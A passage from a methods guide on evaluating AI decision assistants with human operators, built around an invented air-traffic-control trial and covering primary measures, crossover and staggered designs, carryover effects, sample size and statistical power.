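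It is better to report each result in its own units and describe the trade-off. With the assistant, controllers make about one more correct decision in every twelve but take five seconds longer over each decision. The people who run the centre can judge whether the gain in accuracy is worth the delay, and they may decide that five seconds is trivial in quiet traffic but unacceptable at peak times. Hoffman and colleagues likewise argue that practical significance is partly a matter for expert judgement, because in some work a minute saved by one operator is extremely valuable. The table also shows that controllers opened the advice slightly more often in easy traffic than in hard, so the designers might improve the assistant by showing advice only when the problem is difficult.

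### Naming one primary measure

The planners name one of the eight rows as the primary measure before the first session, so that they don't later build the report around whichever looks best. They base the choice on the decision that the trial will inform. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of how AI affects human performance. One complained that people confuse users' current performance with an AI and the performance they might reach after years of practice. If the centre has to decide whether to introduce the assistant next spring, the trial should measure performance after the training that staff will get by then.

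The measure should also be hard to improve without improving the work. Becker and colleagues criticise studies that count lines of code, because AI can make code longer without getting more done. Similarly, the number of recommendations that controllers accept can rise without their work getting better.

For the invented trial, the planners could define the primary measure as the difference between assisted and unassisted sessions in the share of correct decisions across all scenarios, as marked by graders who don't know which sessions were assisted. They would list the other measures separately and set limits on the important ones, such as a drop of no more than 10 percentage points in the share of calls answered in time. They would also commit to reporting the results for wrong advice next to the primary result, and say what they would do if the two conflict. If decisions improve overall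 but controllers miss too many calls or follow too much wrong advice, the centre might have the display redesigned and retest it before anyone uses it with live traffic.

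## Assigning the assistant to operators and sessions

The primary measure for the invented trial compares assisted with unassisted sessions, but the planners must still decide who works with the assistant and when. They could give it to six controllers and not the other six, give it to everyone for one session, or switch it on and off during a session. These arrangements could give different results even with the same controllers, traffic and advice, because people change as they use an assistant and may work differently once they no longer have it.

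Most trials in which people use an algorithm repeatedly don't examine whether its effect changes with use or lingers after its removal. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 such trials from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 examined either question. An AI tool searched for and screened the papers, and one person checked what it extracted, so the count is approximate.

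### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects. Each compares how well people decide at one moment after two different histories with the assistant. The table below uses invented figures in which, after three months, controllers get 70 per cent of decisions right if they have never had the assistant, 76 per cent if they get it for the first time that day, 79 per cent if they have had it throughout, and 66 per cent if they had it until that day and then lost it.

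| Effect | History | Compared with | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Assisted on every decision up to now | Never assisted | 79 − 70 = +9 points |
| Immediate | Assisted for the first time now | Never assisted | 76 − 70 = +6 points |
| Habituation | Assisted on every decision up to now | Assisted for the first time now | 79 − 76 = +3 points |
| Skilling | Assisted on every earlier decision, but not now | Never assisted | 66 − 70 = −4 points |

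The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Managers usually need to know this total before introducing an assistant permanently, but the other effects help explain it. If an assistant does harm at first and helps later, operators probably need more training before they use it on live traffic. If it helps at first and then helps less, operators may have begun to ignore its advice or accept it uncritically. The scores can't distinguish between these two explanations, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing people as well.

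A negative skilling effect means that operators have become worse at working alone. In the invented figures, controllers who lose the assistant do 4 points worse than if they had never had it, so the centre would need a plan for outages.

### Separate groups

The simplest design assigns six controllers at random to work with the assistant throughout and six to work without it. Of the 274 trials, 124 assigned individuals to separate groups this way. The difference between the groups estimates the global effect over the length of the trial. Nobody in the unassisted group has used the assistant, so earlier use can't affect their decisions.

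The drawback is that controllers differ in ability, and chance rarely divides twelve of them into equally able groups. If four are veterans, at least three will end up in the same group about 55 per cent of the time. Planners can prevent that by assigning controllers separately within each band of experience, but people with equal experience also differ. Suppose the controllers' underlying shares of correct decisions have a standard deviation of 10 points. With six controllers in each group making 16 decisions each, the standard error of the difference is then about 8 points, as large as the gain in the invented trial. An unassisted session beforehand would let analysts adjust for each controller's starting level, but it would take another half shift from everyone.

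Controllers who share a break room may also pass on the assistant's solutions to colleagues who don't have it, which would make the groups more alike and shrink the measured effect. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites when people influence one another, but a trial at one centre can't do that.

### The crossover

The crossover compares each controller's assisted session with their own unassisted session, so differences in general ability cancel out. The planners have to balance the order of the two conditions and the matched scenario sets, A and B.

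| Controllers (invented trial) | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Without the assistant, set A | With the assistant, set B |
| 3 | Without the assistant, set B | With the assistant, set A |
| 3 | With the assistant, set A | Without the assistant, set B |
| 3 | With the assistant, set B | Without the assistant, set A |

Six controllers use the assistant in their first session and six in their second. Each set is used equally often with and without the assistant. Each row can also include one controller from each of the three bands of experience. That leaves 13,824 possible assignments, and someone with no stake in the result should have a computer choose one.

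Having half the operators use the assistant first and half use it second keeps practice from biasing the average result. Suppose controllers score 6 points higher in their second session because they know the simulator better, and the assistant adds 8 points. Those who use the assistant second will appear to gain 14 points from it, and those who use it first will appear to gain 2. The average is 8, the true effect. If everyone had used the assistant second, the estimate would have been 14. In 21 of the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, everyone worked without the algorithm first and then with it, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of practice.

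A dropout can upset this balance. In this example, if one controller who was due to use the assistant first withdraws, a simple average over the remaining eleven rises to about 8.5 points. Analysts can avoid this error by averaging the results for each order separately and then taking the midpoint of the two averages.

#### Carryover

Balancing the order does not remove carryover, because only the controllers who start with the assistant can carry anything over from it. Suppose the assistant teaches them a better way to handle crossing traffic, which adds 4 points to their later unassisted work on top of ordinary practice. Their apparent gain from the assistant falls from 2 points to −2, while the other group's stays at 14. The average gain falls from 8 to 6, so the estimate is too low by 2 points, half the carryover. If using the assistant made controllers careless afterwards, the estimate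 would be too high.

In terms of Wang and Baiocchi's effects, treating each session as one point in time, the crossover estimates

(immediate effect in session 1 + immediate effect in session 2 − skilling effect in session 2) / 2.

The formula does not include the habituation effect, because nobody uses the assistant in both sessions. Controllers may still adapt during the eight assisted scenarios, and practice beforehand should get them past their initial confusion. But the invented trial can't show how the assistant would affect their decisions after months of use.

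A crossover with twelve people also provides only a weak test for carryover. Analysts can average each person's scores over both sessions and compare the two orders, whose averages differ by half the carryover. This compares separate groups of six, so with the same spread of ability the standard error of the estimated carryover is about 17 points. A carryover of 10 points would seriously distort the result, but the test would probably miss it. Analysts can also compare only the first sessions, which carryover can't affect, but this uses half the data and no longer cancels differences in ability.

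#### Why a rest period does not erase learning

Medical researchers often leave a gap between the two halves of a crossover so that the first drug can clear the body. A gap between simulator sessions lets tiredness and annoyance fade, and a few weeks of ordinary work may restore some old habits. But controllers who have learned a better technique will keep using it, and those who have learned that the assistant makes mistakes will probably remember. A long gap also gives them more time to discuss the scenarios with colleagues. The planners should give controllers enough time to recover from the first session, but should not assume that it will have no effect on the second.

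*Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of learning between conditions. Twelve university students made tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. They did the same task three times, once with only its name and a brief description of the goal, once with written instructions, and once with an AI that guided them through a headset. The researchers used all six orders of the three conditions.

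On first attempts, 20 per cent succeeded without help, 29 per cent with written instructions and 70 per cent with the AI. On later attempts without help, 67 per cent succeeded if the AI had guided their previous attempt, and 50 per cent if they had used written instructions. Comparing first attempts with and without the AI gives a gain of 50 percentage points, but comparing the AI-guided attempts with the unassisted attempts that followed gives a gain of only 3. A researcher who ran the AI condition first for everyone could have concluded that the AI barely helped.

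Bellos and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the AI is a good teacher. People did better without help after using the AI than after using written instructions, which supports this. But nobody repeated the task without help, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have learned from repetition alone. The paper also doesn't report confidence intervals or the number of attempts behind each percentage, and a few more or fewer successes could change the percentages considerably.

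Controllers in the invented trial should learn less between sessions because they already know their job and the second session contains different traffic, though they might still reuse a general technique from the first.

### Switching the assistant for each decision

Planners could instead randomly decide before each scenario whether the assistant appears. Each controller then makes both assisted and unassisted decisions within the same hour, so practice, tiredness and a poor night's sleep affect both about equally. This makes the design attractive when few operators can take part. Forty-six of the reviewed trials mixed assisted and unassisted decisions in this way. Trials that randomised individual decisions had a median of about 28 decision-makers, compared with about 100 in those that randomised people.

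However, such a trial estimates the effect of advice on people who get it only part of the time, but a centre that installs the assistant will probably leave it on. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes three ways the pattern of exposure could change how people respond. Someone who sees advice in only some cases may ignore it to treat all cases alike. Someone who gets many warnings may run out of capacity to act on them. Someone who sees the advice turn out wrong may stop trusting it.

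For the first of these, they assume that the probability of following advice that contradicts one's own judgement rises linearly with the share of past cases that came with advice. Suppose this probability is 20 per cent for a person who has seen no advice and 60 per cent for one who always gets it. Suppose also that following all the advice would raise the share of cases in which the person intervenes by 30 points. Constant advice then raises that share by 0.60 × 30 = 18 points. If the person gets advice in half the cases, the probability of following it is 40 per cent, and the measured effect is 12 points. In their formula, the shortfall is *ad*/2, where *a* is the rise in the probability of following advice (0.4) and *d* is the effect of following all of it (30 points). If warnings exhaust people's capacity, switching case by case instead overestimates the effect of constant advice.

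Wang and Baiocchi carry the calculation through to whether decisions are right. In their model of growing reliance, the probability of agreeing with the assistant rises with past exposure. If a trial switches the assistant on for a share *p* of decisions, the error in its estimate approaches

−(1 − *p*)(2μ − 1)β

as the trial gets longer. Here μ is the share of advice that is right, and β is how much the probability of agreement rises between no past exposure and constant exposure. With *p* = 0.5, μ = 0.75 and β = 0.2, the result is −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.05, so the trial underestimates the assistant's effect by 5 percentage points.

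In the formula, operators who have the assistant half the time build up only half the extra reliance, so they agree with it 10 percentage points less often than constant users would. The model has only two possible decisions, so agreeing with the assistant is right 75 per cent of the time and disagreeing is right 25 per cent of the time. Each point of lost agreement therefore lowers accuracy by half a point, and the 10-point drop lowers it by 5 points. Controllers have more than two options, so for them the figure is only a rough guide.

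The error is smaller in a shorter trial because reliance takes time to grow. Over 16 decisions, the full formula gives an underestimate of about 4.4 points if reliance adapts quickly (half its level carries over from one decision to the next) and 2.5 points if it adapts slowly (nine-tenths carries over). Other kinds of adaptation change the size and direction of the error.

| Assumed change in behaviour | Long-run error, with *p* = 0.5 and μ = 0.75 |
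|---|---|
| Operators agree more as they gain exposure (β = 0.2) | −5 points |
| Operators agree less after seeing the assistant make errors (β = −0.2) | +1.25 points |
| Operators learn when the assistant is right (β = 0.2) | −10 points |

The error is largest in the last row, where operators learn to tell right advice from wrong. Switching the assistant on and off would therefore hide much of the benefit of good training. The planners can't correct for this afterwards unless they know how the controllers adapt, which they can't learn from 16 decisions by each of twelve people.

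### One judge and 1,891 cases

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, used this design with a single participant and a great many decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail. The researchers tested a risk assessment that uses age and criminal history to score the chance that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The assessment also recommends one of the two decisions.

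Court staff calculated the scores for every case, but gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Only the clerk who issued the numbers knew which number would come next, so prosecutors could not steer particular cases towards either group. The first analysis covered 1,891 cases.

The printout barely changed how often the judge required bail, from 238 of 943 cases without it (about 25 per cent) to 243 of 948 with it (about 26 per cent). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge agreed with the algorithm's recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing it and 75.5 per cent after seeing it, a rise of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. With the printout, the judge required bail more often when the algorithm recommended it (52 per cent against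 43) and less often when the algorithm recommended release (11 per cent against 15), and these changes almost cancelled out in the total.

More agreement did not clearly mean better decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who went on to miss court or commit a crime, or required bail from someone who would have done neither if released without it. Nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done without it. But randomisation makes the two groups of cases alike on average, so researchers can still calculate the difference in error rates from the people the judge released. The printout did not significantly reduce the judge's errors. Following the recommendations alone would have imposed unnecessary bail on more people than the judge's decisions did. The data were interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the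 results mainly to illustrate their method.

With almost 2,000 cases, the experiment gives a fairly precise estimate for this judge but reveals little about any other.

The estimate also describes a judge who saw the printout in about half of all cases. Imai and colleagues assumed that seeing it in one case did not influence decisions in others, and a statistical test found no evidence against this. Raji and Liu object that the test could not have detected the problem they describe. It checks whether the order of cases with and without the printout matters, but every reordering leaves the share of cases with a printout at about half. The test would miss a judge who ignored the scores because they came only half the time. It might also miss one who learned from the printouts which features mattered and applied that lesson to every case.

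Raji and Liu used the data to simulate what would happen if two judges each got the scores in half their cases, or if one got them in every case and the other in none. The choice changed the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges followed Raji and Liu's own model of growing responsiveness, so these figures show how serious the problem could be but aren't evidence that the real judge behaved this way.

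### Repeated phases within one operator

Switching the assistant on or off after every decision gives an operator no time to get used to working with or without it. If only one or two people do a job, researchers can instead leave the assistant on for some whole sessions and off for others. They might arrange one controller's sessions in pairs and toss a coin to decide which session in each pair uses the assistant. They can then estimate how short periods of assistance affect that controller.

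This takes at least ten sessions, which may be more than planners expect. If the assistant made no difference and ties were impossible, the controller would still do better with it in all four pairs of sessions one time in 16, and in all five pairs one time in 32. Even a perfect record therefore needs five pairs to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. At half a shift per session, that takes five full shifts from one person, and the researchers would also need ten matched scenario sets.

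Phases work best when an effect appears and disappears with the assistant. If the assistant saves time by collecting weather data on one screen, the saving should vanish when the screen is switched off. If the assistant teaches a technique, performance in later unassisted phases will improve too, and the difference between phases will shrink. For example, if a controller scores 70 per cent without the assistant, 80 with it, 79 when it is off again and 84 when it returns, the 79 suggests that something carried over, but ordinary practice could have produced the same pattern. A second controller who worked all four phases without the assistant would help to separate the two explanations, although one person is a weak comparison.

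### Staggered start and removal

Another way to study learning is to start everyone without the assistant and introduce it to different people at different times. Researchers can then compare people who have just received it with those who are still waiting and those who have had it for longer. This suits a planned rollout. For example, a national service that already intends to install an assistant at 22 centres can draw lots for the order and compare the centres as the rollout proceeds. Only two of the reviewed trials introduced an algorithm in steps like this.

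Wang and Baiocchi add staggered removal. In their version, some people always have the assistant, some never do, and at each later time point one group receives it and another loses it. Researchers can then estimate all four effects, including how getting used to the assistant affects people's unaided decisions.

The drawback of this design is that it needs many groups. With *T* time points, it has two constant groups, plus a starting group and a removal group for each time point after the first, which makes 2*T* groups. Putting one person in each group therefore takes at least 2*T* operators. If each of the 16 scored decisions in the invented trial counted as a time point, the planners would need 32 controllers. The version that Wang and Baiocchi calculate to be most efficient spreads people unevenly over the groups and needs more operators.

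The planners could instead treat each session as a time point. Two time points give four groups, so twelve controllers would allow three in each. Two groups would have the assistant in only one session, in opposite orders, as in the crossover. The third would have it in both sessions and the fourth in neither. But the planners would then have to estimate the skilling effect by comparing three controllers with three others in the second session. Under the earlier assumption about ability, the estimate would have a standard error of about 15 points, so the trial could detect only a very large loss or gain of skill.

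Wang and Baiocchi ran simulations comparing their design with switching the assistant for each decision. They measured total error, which combines bias and random variation. In the simulations of growing reliance, their design had lower total error only with at least about 175 decision-makers when carryover was strong (β = 0.2), about 833 when it was moderate (β = 0.1) and about 3,678 when it was weak (β = 0.05). With fewer decision-makers, the design removed a bias but added so much random variation that total error was higher.

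The simulation results depended on how people adapted. When decision-makers gradually learned which advice to trust and carryover was strong, the staggered design did better at every sample size. When they lost trust after errors, it needed more than 5,800 people even with strong carryover. The design is not a sensible choice for twelve controllers, who are too few to fill its groups properly. Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering separate groups when few decision-makers are available.

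### Choosing a design

With about a dozen operators, planners should use a crossover unless they expect a large carryover. They can work out roughly how large. The crossover's error from carryover is half the carryover, while separate groups add random error because their members differ in ability. If both designs collect the same number of decisions, separate groups have the lower total error once carryover exceeds about

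4*s* / √*N*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the operators' underlying ability and *N* is their number. With a standard deviation of 10 points and twelve controllers, the threshold is 11.5 points. With 100 controllers it would be 4 points, so the case for separate groups grows with the number of people.

The planners can't know the carryover in advance, but they can make a reasonable guess from what the assistant does. An assistant that recommends a heading without giving a reason probably teaches an experienced controller little in one session, while one that explains each solution may teach a good deal, especially to newer staff. In the guidance study, the students' unaided success rose from 20 to 67 per cent. Part of that 47-point rise came from repeating the task, but it is so far above the threshold that a crossover would be a poor choice for a similar trial.

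Planners should switch the assistant on or off from one decision to the next only if operators will also have it intermittently in real work, or if there is good reason to think they won't adapt to it. When there are only one or two operators, planners should use repeated phases and limit their conclusions to those people. They could consider a staggered start when an organisation is introducing an assistant at many sites and can randomise the order.

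The invented trial meets the conditions for a crossover because its controllers are experienced, the traffic differs between sessions, and the centre can spare each controller for only two sessions. Its planners' next step is to work out how precise the result will be. If the centre also wants to know what happens after six months, it will have to test controllers again after adoption and keep a comparable group without the assistant until that test.

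## How many operators, sessions and scenarios are enough

Researchers often choose the size of a trial by convention. *Argus* (Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues, 2020) cites a minimum of twelve participants, a convention in research on human-computer interaction, which the invented trial happens to meet. Twelve may be plenty or far too few, depending on how much the operators, scenarios and decisions vary. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2023) lists better reasons for choosing a number: the researchers can measure almost the whole population, their resources allow no more, or they have calculated what they need for a given accuracy or power. In a trial with controllers, resources usually set the limit, so the planners have to work out what they could learn from the trial they can run, and whether that is worth the controllers' time.

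### Where the uncertainty comes from

Each controller in the invented trial makes eight decisions with the assistant and eight without. A controller's apparent gain is the share of correct decisions with the assistant minus the share without it, and the trial's estimate is the average of the twelve apparent gains. The subtraction cancels out a controller's general ability, but three other kinds of variation remain.

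One source of variation is chance in each decision. A controller who would get 70 per cent of decisions right in the long run could easily get four or seven out of eight right in a test. The variance of a single right-or-wrong decision is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of getting it right. With the invented results, that is 0.21 without the assistant and 0.17 with it. With eight decisions in each condition, chance alone gives one controller's apparent gain a variance of (0.21 + 0.17)/8 = 0.048. The square root is 0.22, so chance typically moves one controller's apparent gain by about 22 percentage points.

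Controllers also differ in their true gain from the assistant. Suppose these gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of controllers are within 10 points of the average. The assistant also helps more in some scenarios than in others, so a different set of sixteen scenarios would have given a different average gain.

The squared standard error of the trial's estimate is the sum of three terms:

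SE² = (*v*₀ + *v*₁) / (*N* × *m*) + *b*² / *N* + *s*² / *S*

Here *v*₀ and *v*₁ are the variances of one decision without and with the assistant, *N* is the number of operators, *m* is the number of decisions each makes per condition, and *S* is the number of scenarios. The standard deviation of the true gain is *b* across operators and *s* across scenarios. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2016) gives an equivalent formula for experiments in which half the people see each set of material in one condition and half see it in the other, as in the crossover chosen for the invented trial.

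Adding operators or collecting more decisions from each operator shrinks the chance term. The second term shrinks only with more operators, and the third shrinks only with more scenarios.

### More decisions or more operators

If the assistant helps equally in every scenario, the third term is zero and the standard error of the invented trial is √((0.048 + 0.010)/12) = 0.069, or about 7 points.

A trial has 80 per cent power when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero, if the standard error is known. In the invented trial, analysts have to estimate it from twelve differences, which means the effect must be about 3.1 standard errors, or about 21 points. Unassisted controllers are right 70 per cent of the time, so the assistant would have to bring them to 91 per cent for the trial to have that power.

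| Invented trial, equal benefit in all scenarios | Standard error | Gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 12 operators, 8 decisions per condition | 6.9 points | 21 points |
| 12 operators, 80 decisions per condition | 3.5 points | 11 points |
| 12 operators, unlimited decisions | 2.9 points | 9 points |
| 24 operators, 8 decisions per condition | 4.9 points | 14 points |

Collecting ten times as many decisions from the same twelve controllers roughly halves the smallest gain the study can detect, but it requires 240 sessions instead of 24. Doubling the number of controllers achieves more than half of that improvement with 48 sessions. Even with unlimited decisions from the twelve, the planners would know those controllers' gains exactly but would still be unsure about everyone else's.

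These results depend on the assumption that true gains vary between operators with a standard deviation of 10 points. If that standard deviation were 20 points, the standard error would be 8.5 points with eight decisions per condition, and the smallest detectable gain would be about 18 points even with unlimited decisions. The trial can't show which assumption is right. Chance alone would give the twelve apparent gains a standard deviation of about 22 points. Real differences of 10 points would raise that only to 24, and an estimate from twelve people is uncertain by about 5 points. The planners should therefore try several values for the variation between operators, including a pessimistic one.

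The claim can also be narrower. If the centre employs 24 controllers and wants to know only about them, testing 12 halves the second term because only half the workforce is unmeasured. Testing all 24 removes the term, so Lakens's first reason is a good one for a small specialist unit. Chance would still affect the result, which would not apply to another centre or to next year's recruits.

The estimate of harm from wrong advice is much less precise than the overall result because each controller makes only two relevant decisions per condition. The estimate's standard error is about 14 points, so the trial can reliably detect only a change of about 44 points or more. The 25-point loss in the invented results is large enough to worry the centre, but a trial of this size would often fail to confirm it.

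### Scenarios are a sample too

Suppose the assistant's benefit also varies between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The assistant might add 25 points when two aircraft converge slowly and nothing when a pilot reads back the wrong level. Over sixteen scenarios, this variation contributes a standard error of 15/√16, or nearly 4 points, which stays the same however many controllers take part.

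| Operators (invented trial, 16 scenarios) | Standard error, equal benefit in all scenarios | Standard error, benefit varying by 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| 24 | 4.9 points | 6.2 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 4.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.8 points |

With twelve controllers, the detectable gain rises from 21 points to roughly 25. Even with unlimited controllers, the trial would detect a true gain of 8 points only about half the time. A confidence interval of 5 points either side of the estimate would need about 90 controllers if all scenarios benefited equally. If the benefit varies by 15 points between scenarios, no number of controllers will produce that interval from sixteen scenarios.

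Judd and colleagues show that power has this kind of ceiling in many designs. In one of their examples, people respond to eight widely differing items, four in each condition. By their formula, the power to detect a medium-sized effect levels off at roughly 20 per cent even with unlimited participants. That design is worse than the invented crossover because each condition uses different items, so differences in difficulty add to the error. If the invented trial's planners always used set A with the assistant and set B without it, and difficulty varied by 20 points between scenarios, the comparison would have an extra standard error of 10 points. Swapping the sets for half the controllers removes this extra error.

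The calculation needs the scenario term if the centre wants to generalise beyond the scenarios it tested. Most centres do, because they want to know how controllers will handle future traffic, which will differ from the test. A centre that only wants to know how controllers handle a fixed list of sixteen emergencies can drop the term if it tests all sixteen. The experiment with 462 students and nurses used only ten intensive care patients, which limits what it can show about other patients.

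For a fixed number of decisions, it usually helps most to enlarge whichever sample, controllers or scenarios, is smaller or contributes more variation. Suppose the planners can collect 288 decisions instead of 192. Adding six controllers would reduce the standard error from 7.9 points to 6.8, while giving the original twelve controllers eight more scenarios each would reduce it to 6.6. If true gains varied between controllers by 20 points rather than 10, adding controllers would be the better choice. Adding scenarios takes fewer people off the roster, but it makes each session 50% longer, and tired controllers may make different mistakes.

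Judd and colleagues also point out that giving each participant different material always provides more statistical power than giving everyone the same material, if the number of responses per person stays the same. With 192 scenarios, each used once, the standard error in the invented trial would fall from 7.9 points to 7.0. But writing and checking 192 answer keys could take more work than that improvement justifies, and scenarios that differ only in callsigns and headings would not count as new ones. Three or four sets of sixteen scenarios might be a reasonable compromise.

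The same reasoning applies when another centre repeats the trial. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a direct replication should use new participants and new but comparable stimuli, often more stimuli than the original study used. If twelve new controllers worked through the original sixteen scenarios, any quirk of those scenarios would affect both trials, and the second would look like independent confirmation when it was not.

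### What extra sessions add

A second or third session with the same controller adds decisions and averages out good and bad days. Suppose each controller's accuracy varies by 8 points from day to day. A good or bad day then affects all eight decisions in a session. With one session per condition, this raises the hypothetical trial's standard error from 6.9 to 7.7 points, again ignoring variation between scenarios.

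If the planners collect 32 decisions per condition in one very long session, the standard error is 5.4 points. Spreading them over four sessions of eight decisions on different days lowers it to 4.6 but brings the total to 96 sessions. If 48 controllers each worked two sessions instead, the total would be the same and the standard error would be 3.8. Repeated sessions are therefore a good use of controllers' time only when the planners can't recruit more controllers.

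Repeat sessions with the same controllers also let the analyst look for learning, since a controller's gain may grow from the first week to the fourth as the assistant becomes familiar. Measuring this growth is harder than measuring the average gain, because the analyst subtracts one noisy difference from another. With twelve controllers and eight decisions in each session, the standard error of the change in gain is about 10 points, so the trial could detect only a change of about 31 points or more. The planners have to decide in advance whether the target effect is the gain in the first sessions, in the last ones, or on average, because adding sessions changes what the average means.

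### Significant results that exaggerate

Low power is often described as a risk of missing something, but it also distorts what the trial finds. Suppose the assistant's true gain is 5 points. With twelve operators, an estimate is statistically significant only if it is at least 2.2 standard errors from zero, which is about 15 points here. A significant estimate must therefore be at least three times too large. (The threshold shifts somewhat with the spread that the twelve controllers happen to show.)

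The trial would reach significance about one time in ten, and roughly one in twenty of those significant results would indicate that the assistant does harm. If ten centres ran the same trial and only the one with a significant result published it, readers would probably see a reported gain of at least 15 points. A manager who bought the assistant on that evidence would get less benefit than expected, even though the analysis contained no mistakes.

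In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call overstatement of an effect's size a Type M (magnitude) error and an estimate in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. Neither error is much of a concern at 80 per cent power, where significant estimates are on average only 12 per cent too large. Overstatement becomes a problem below 50 per cent power, and wrong signs below about 10 per cent.

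Their main example shows that even a large sample can give misleading results when the true effect is small. A study of 2,972 people reported that 56 per cent of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, against 48 per cent for other parents, a significant difference of 8 points. Other research on sex ratios has mostly found differences of around 1 point, rising to about 3 points at most in times of poverty and famine. Gelman and Carlin expect the true difference to be well under 1 point. If it were 1 point, a significant result from that study would have the wrong sign 19 per cent of the time and would overstate the difference eightfold on average. If it were 0.3 points, a significant result would have the wrong sign about 40 per cent of the time and would overstate the difference 25-fold on average.

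These calculations need a plausible true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the trial's own data. They distrust small pilots, since an interesting pilot result is probably an overestimate. They also criticise the common practice of calculating power for the smallest effect that matters, because the true effect may well be smaller. If the centre would adopt the assistant only for a gain of 10 points, its planners still need to know whether the trial could detect 10. But they should repeat the calculation with the gain they expect, taken from earlier trials of similar tools and reduced to allow for publication bias. If they expect 5 points, they will know before the first session to treat a result of 16 as a likely overestimate.

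### Power calculated after the result

When a trial finds no significant effect, analysts often calculate its power by treating the observed effect as the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, prove that this "observed power" adds no information, because it can be calculated from the *p*-value. A result exactly at the 5 per cent threshold always has an observed power of about 50 per cent, and a less significant result has less. If the invented trial's standard error came out as planned, its 8-point gain would have a *p*-value of about 0.25 and an observed power of about 20 per cent.

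Observed power can also mislead people about which trial is better evidence of no effect. Suppose two trials both find a gain of 8 points that isn't significant, with standard errors of 5 and 7 points. The first trial's data fit the idea of no effect less well, because its estimate is further from zero in standard errors. But it has the higher observed power, so anyone who argues "we had good power and still found nothing" would treat it as the better evidence that the assistant has no effect. Hoenig and Heisey find the same paradox when analysts use the observed spread to calculate, after the trial, what size of effect it could have detected. They recommend confidence intervals instead, which show which gains and losses are still consistent with the data.

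Sources disagree somewhat about how far the criticism applies. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) defends some power calculations based on observed effects, but agrees that they are often uninformative for a single test. Gelman and Carlin also recommend calculations after a trial, especially when the result is significant, but their method avoids the circularity by taking the assumed effect from other research. It also makes sense to use one trial's observed spread when planning the next.

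### The case for studying a few people closely

Smith and Little (2018) argue in *Small is beautiful* that a trial with few participants need not be weak. If researchers measure each person precisely enough, they argue, every participant is a separate replication of the experiment. They also argue that some of psychology's most durable findings came from intensive measurement of very few people. Hermann Ebbinghaus, for example, worked out how memory fades by testing only himself. Papers on vision still often report two or three observers, and Smith and Little see no sign there of the failed replications that have troubled social psychology.

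They support this with a simulation of response times. Each simulated person completed 400 trials in each of four conditions, and the effect existed in some people but not in others. With only four people, analysing each person separately detected the effect more than 90 per cent of the time in those who had it. A conventional test of the group average did about as well when all four had the effect, but its power dropped to about 30 per cent when any of them lacked it. Larger groups, up to 128 people, raised the power of the group test, but it still did not show that people differed. They write that an experimenter who finds the effect in ten of twelve people can reasonably claim a fairly replicable result.

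The average gain from an assistant can hide differences between operators. An average gain of 8 points could mean that all twelve controllers improve a little, or that four improve by 24 points and eight not at all. The centre would respond differently in each case.

Smith and Little say the argument depends on having many precise measurements, on one trial not strongly influencing the next, and on practice and careful control having made people fairly consistent. They recommend more participants when researchers can collect only limited data from each person, when observation changes the behaviour, or when the aim is to estimate a population average.

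The invented trial fails the first condition because one controller's apparent gain has a standard error of 22 points from chance alone, which is too large for each controller to count as a replication. With 400 decisions in each experimental condition, the standard error would fall to 3 points, but at eight decisions per session, each controller would need 100 sessions, or 50 full shifts. By then, they would know the assistant far better than any new user. The approach suits simpler tasks that people can repeat hundreds of times in an afternoon, such as a timed search for an aircraft that the assistant has highlighted.

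Judd, Westfall and Kenny's results show that the argument has a gap even when there are many measurements. If four controllers all work through the same sixteen scenarios, the study has four replications across people but none across scenarios. All four may benefit because those scenarios happen to suit the assistant, and their agreement would then look like stronger evidence than it is. Vision scientists can often ignore this problem because one patch of light is much like another, but traffic situations differ in many ways at once.

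Agreement among very few people is also weaker evidence about the workforce than it seems. If the assistant clearly helped all four controllers, the result would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with it helping slightly under half of the workforce.

At the other extreme, *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* argues that even research on small populations needs adequate statistical power, and that underpowered studies mostly produce negative findings and false positives. That criticism is fair when researchers report only whether a result was significant. But a small trial can still contribute to a later synthesis if researchers publish the estimate, the interval around it and each controller's results, provided nobody treats the trial as conclusive.

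The invented trial's analysts should report all twelve individual gains, as Smith and Little would want, but the gains are too noisy to show who benefits. Judd and colleagues' calculation is the right one for a claim about controllers and traffic in general. Smith and Little acknowledge that many researchers prefer a compromise, a hierarchical model that estimates individual effects and the spread between people together, but they warn that it can give misleading results if its assumptions about the population are wrong.

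### Planning by simulation

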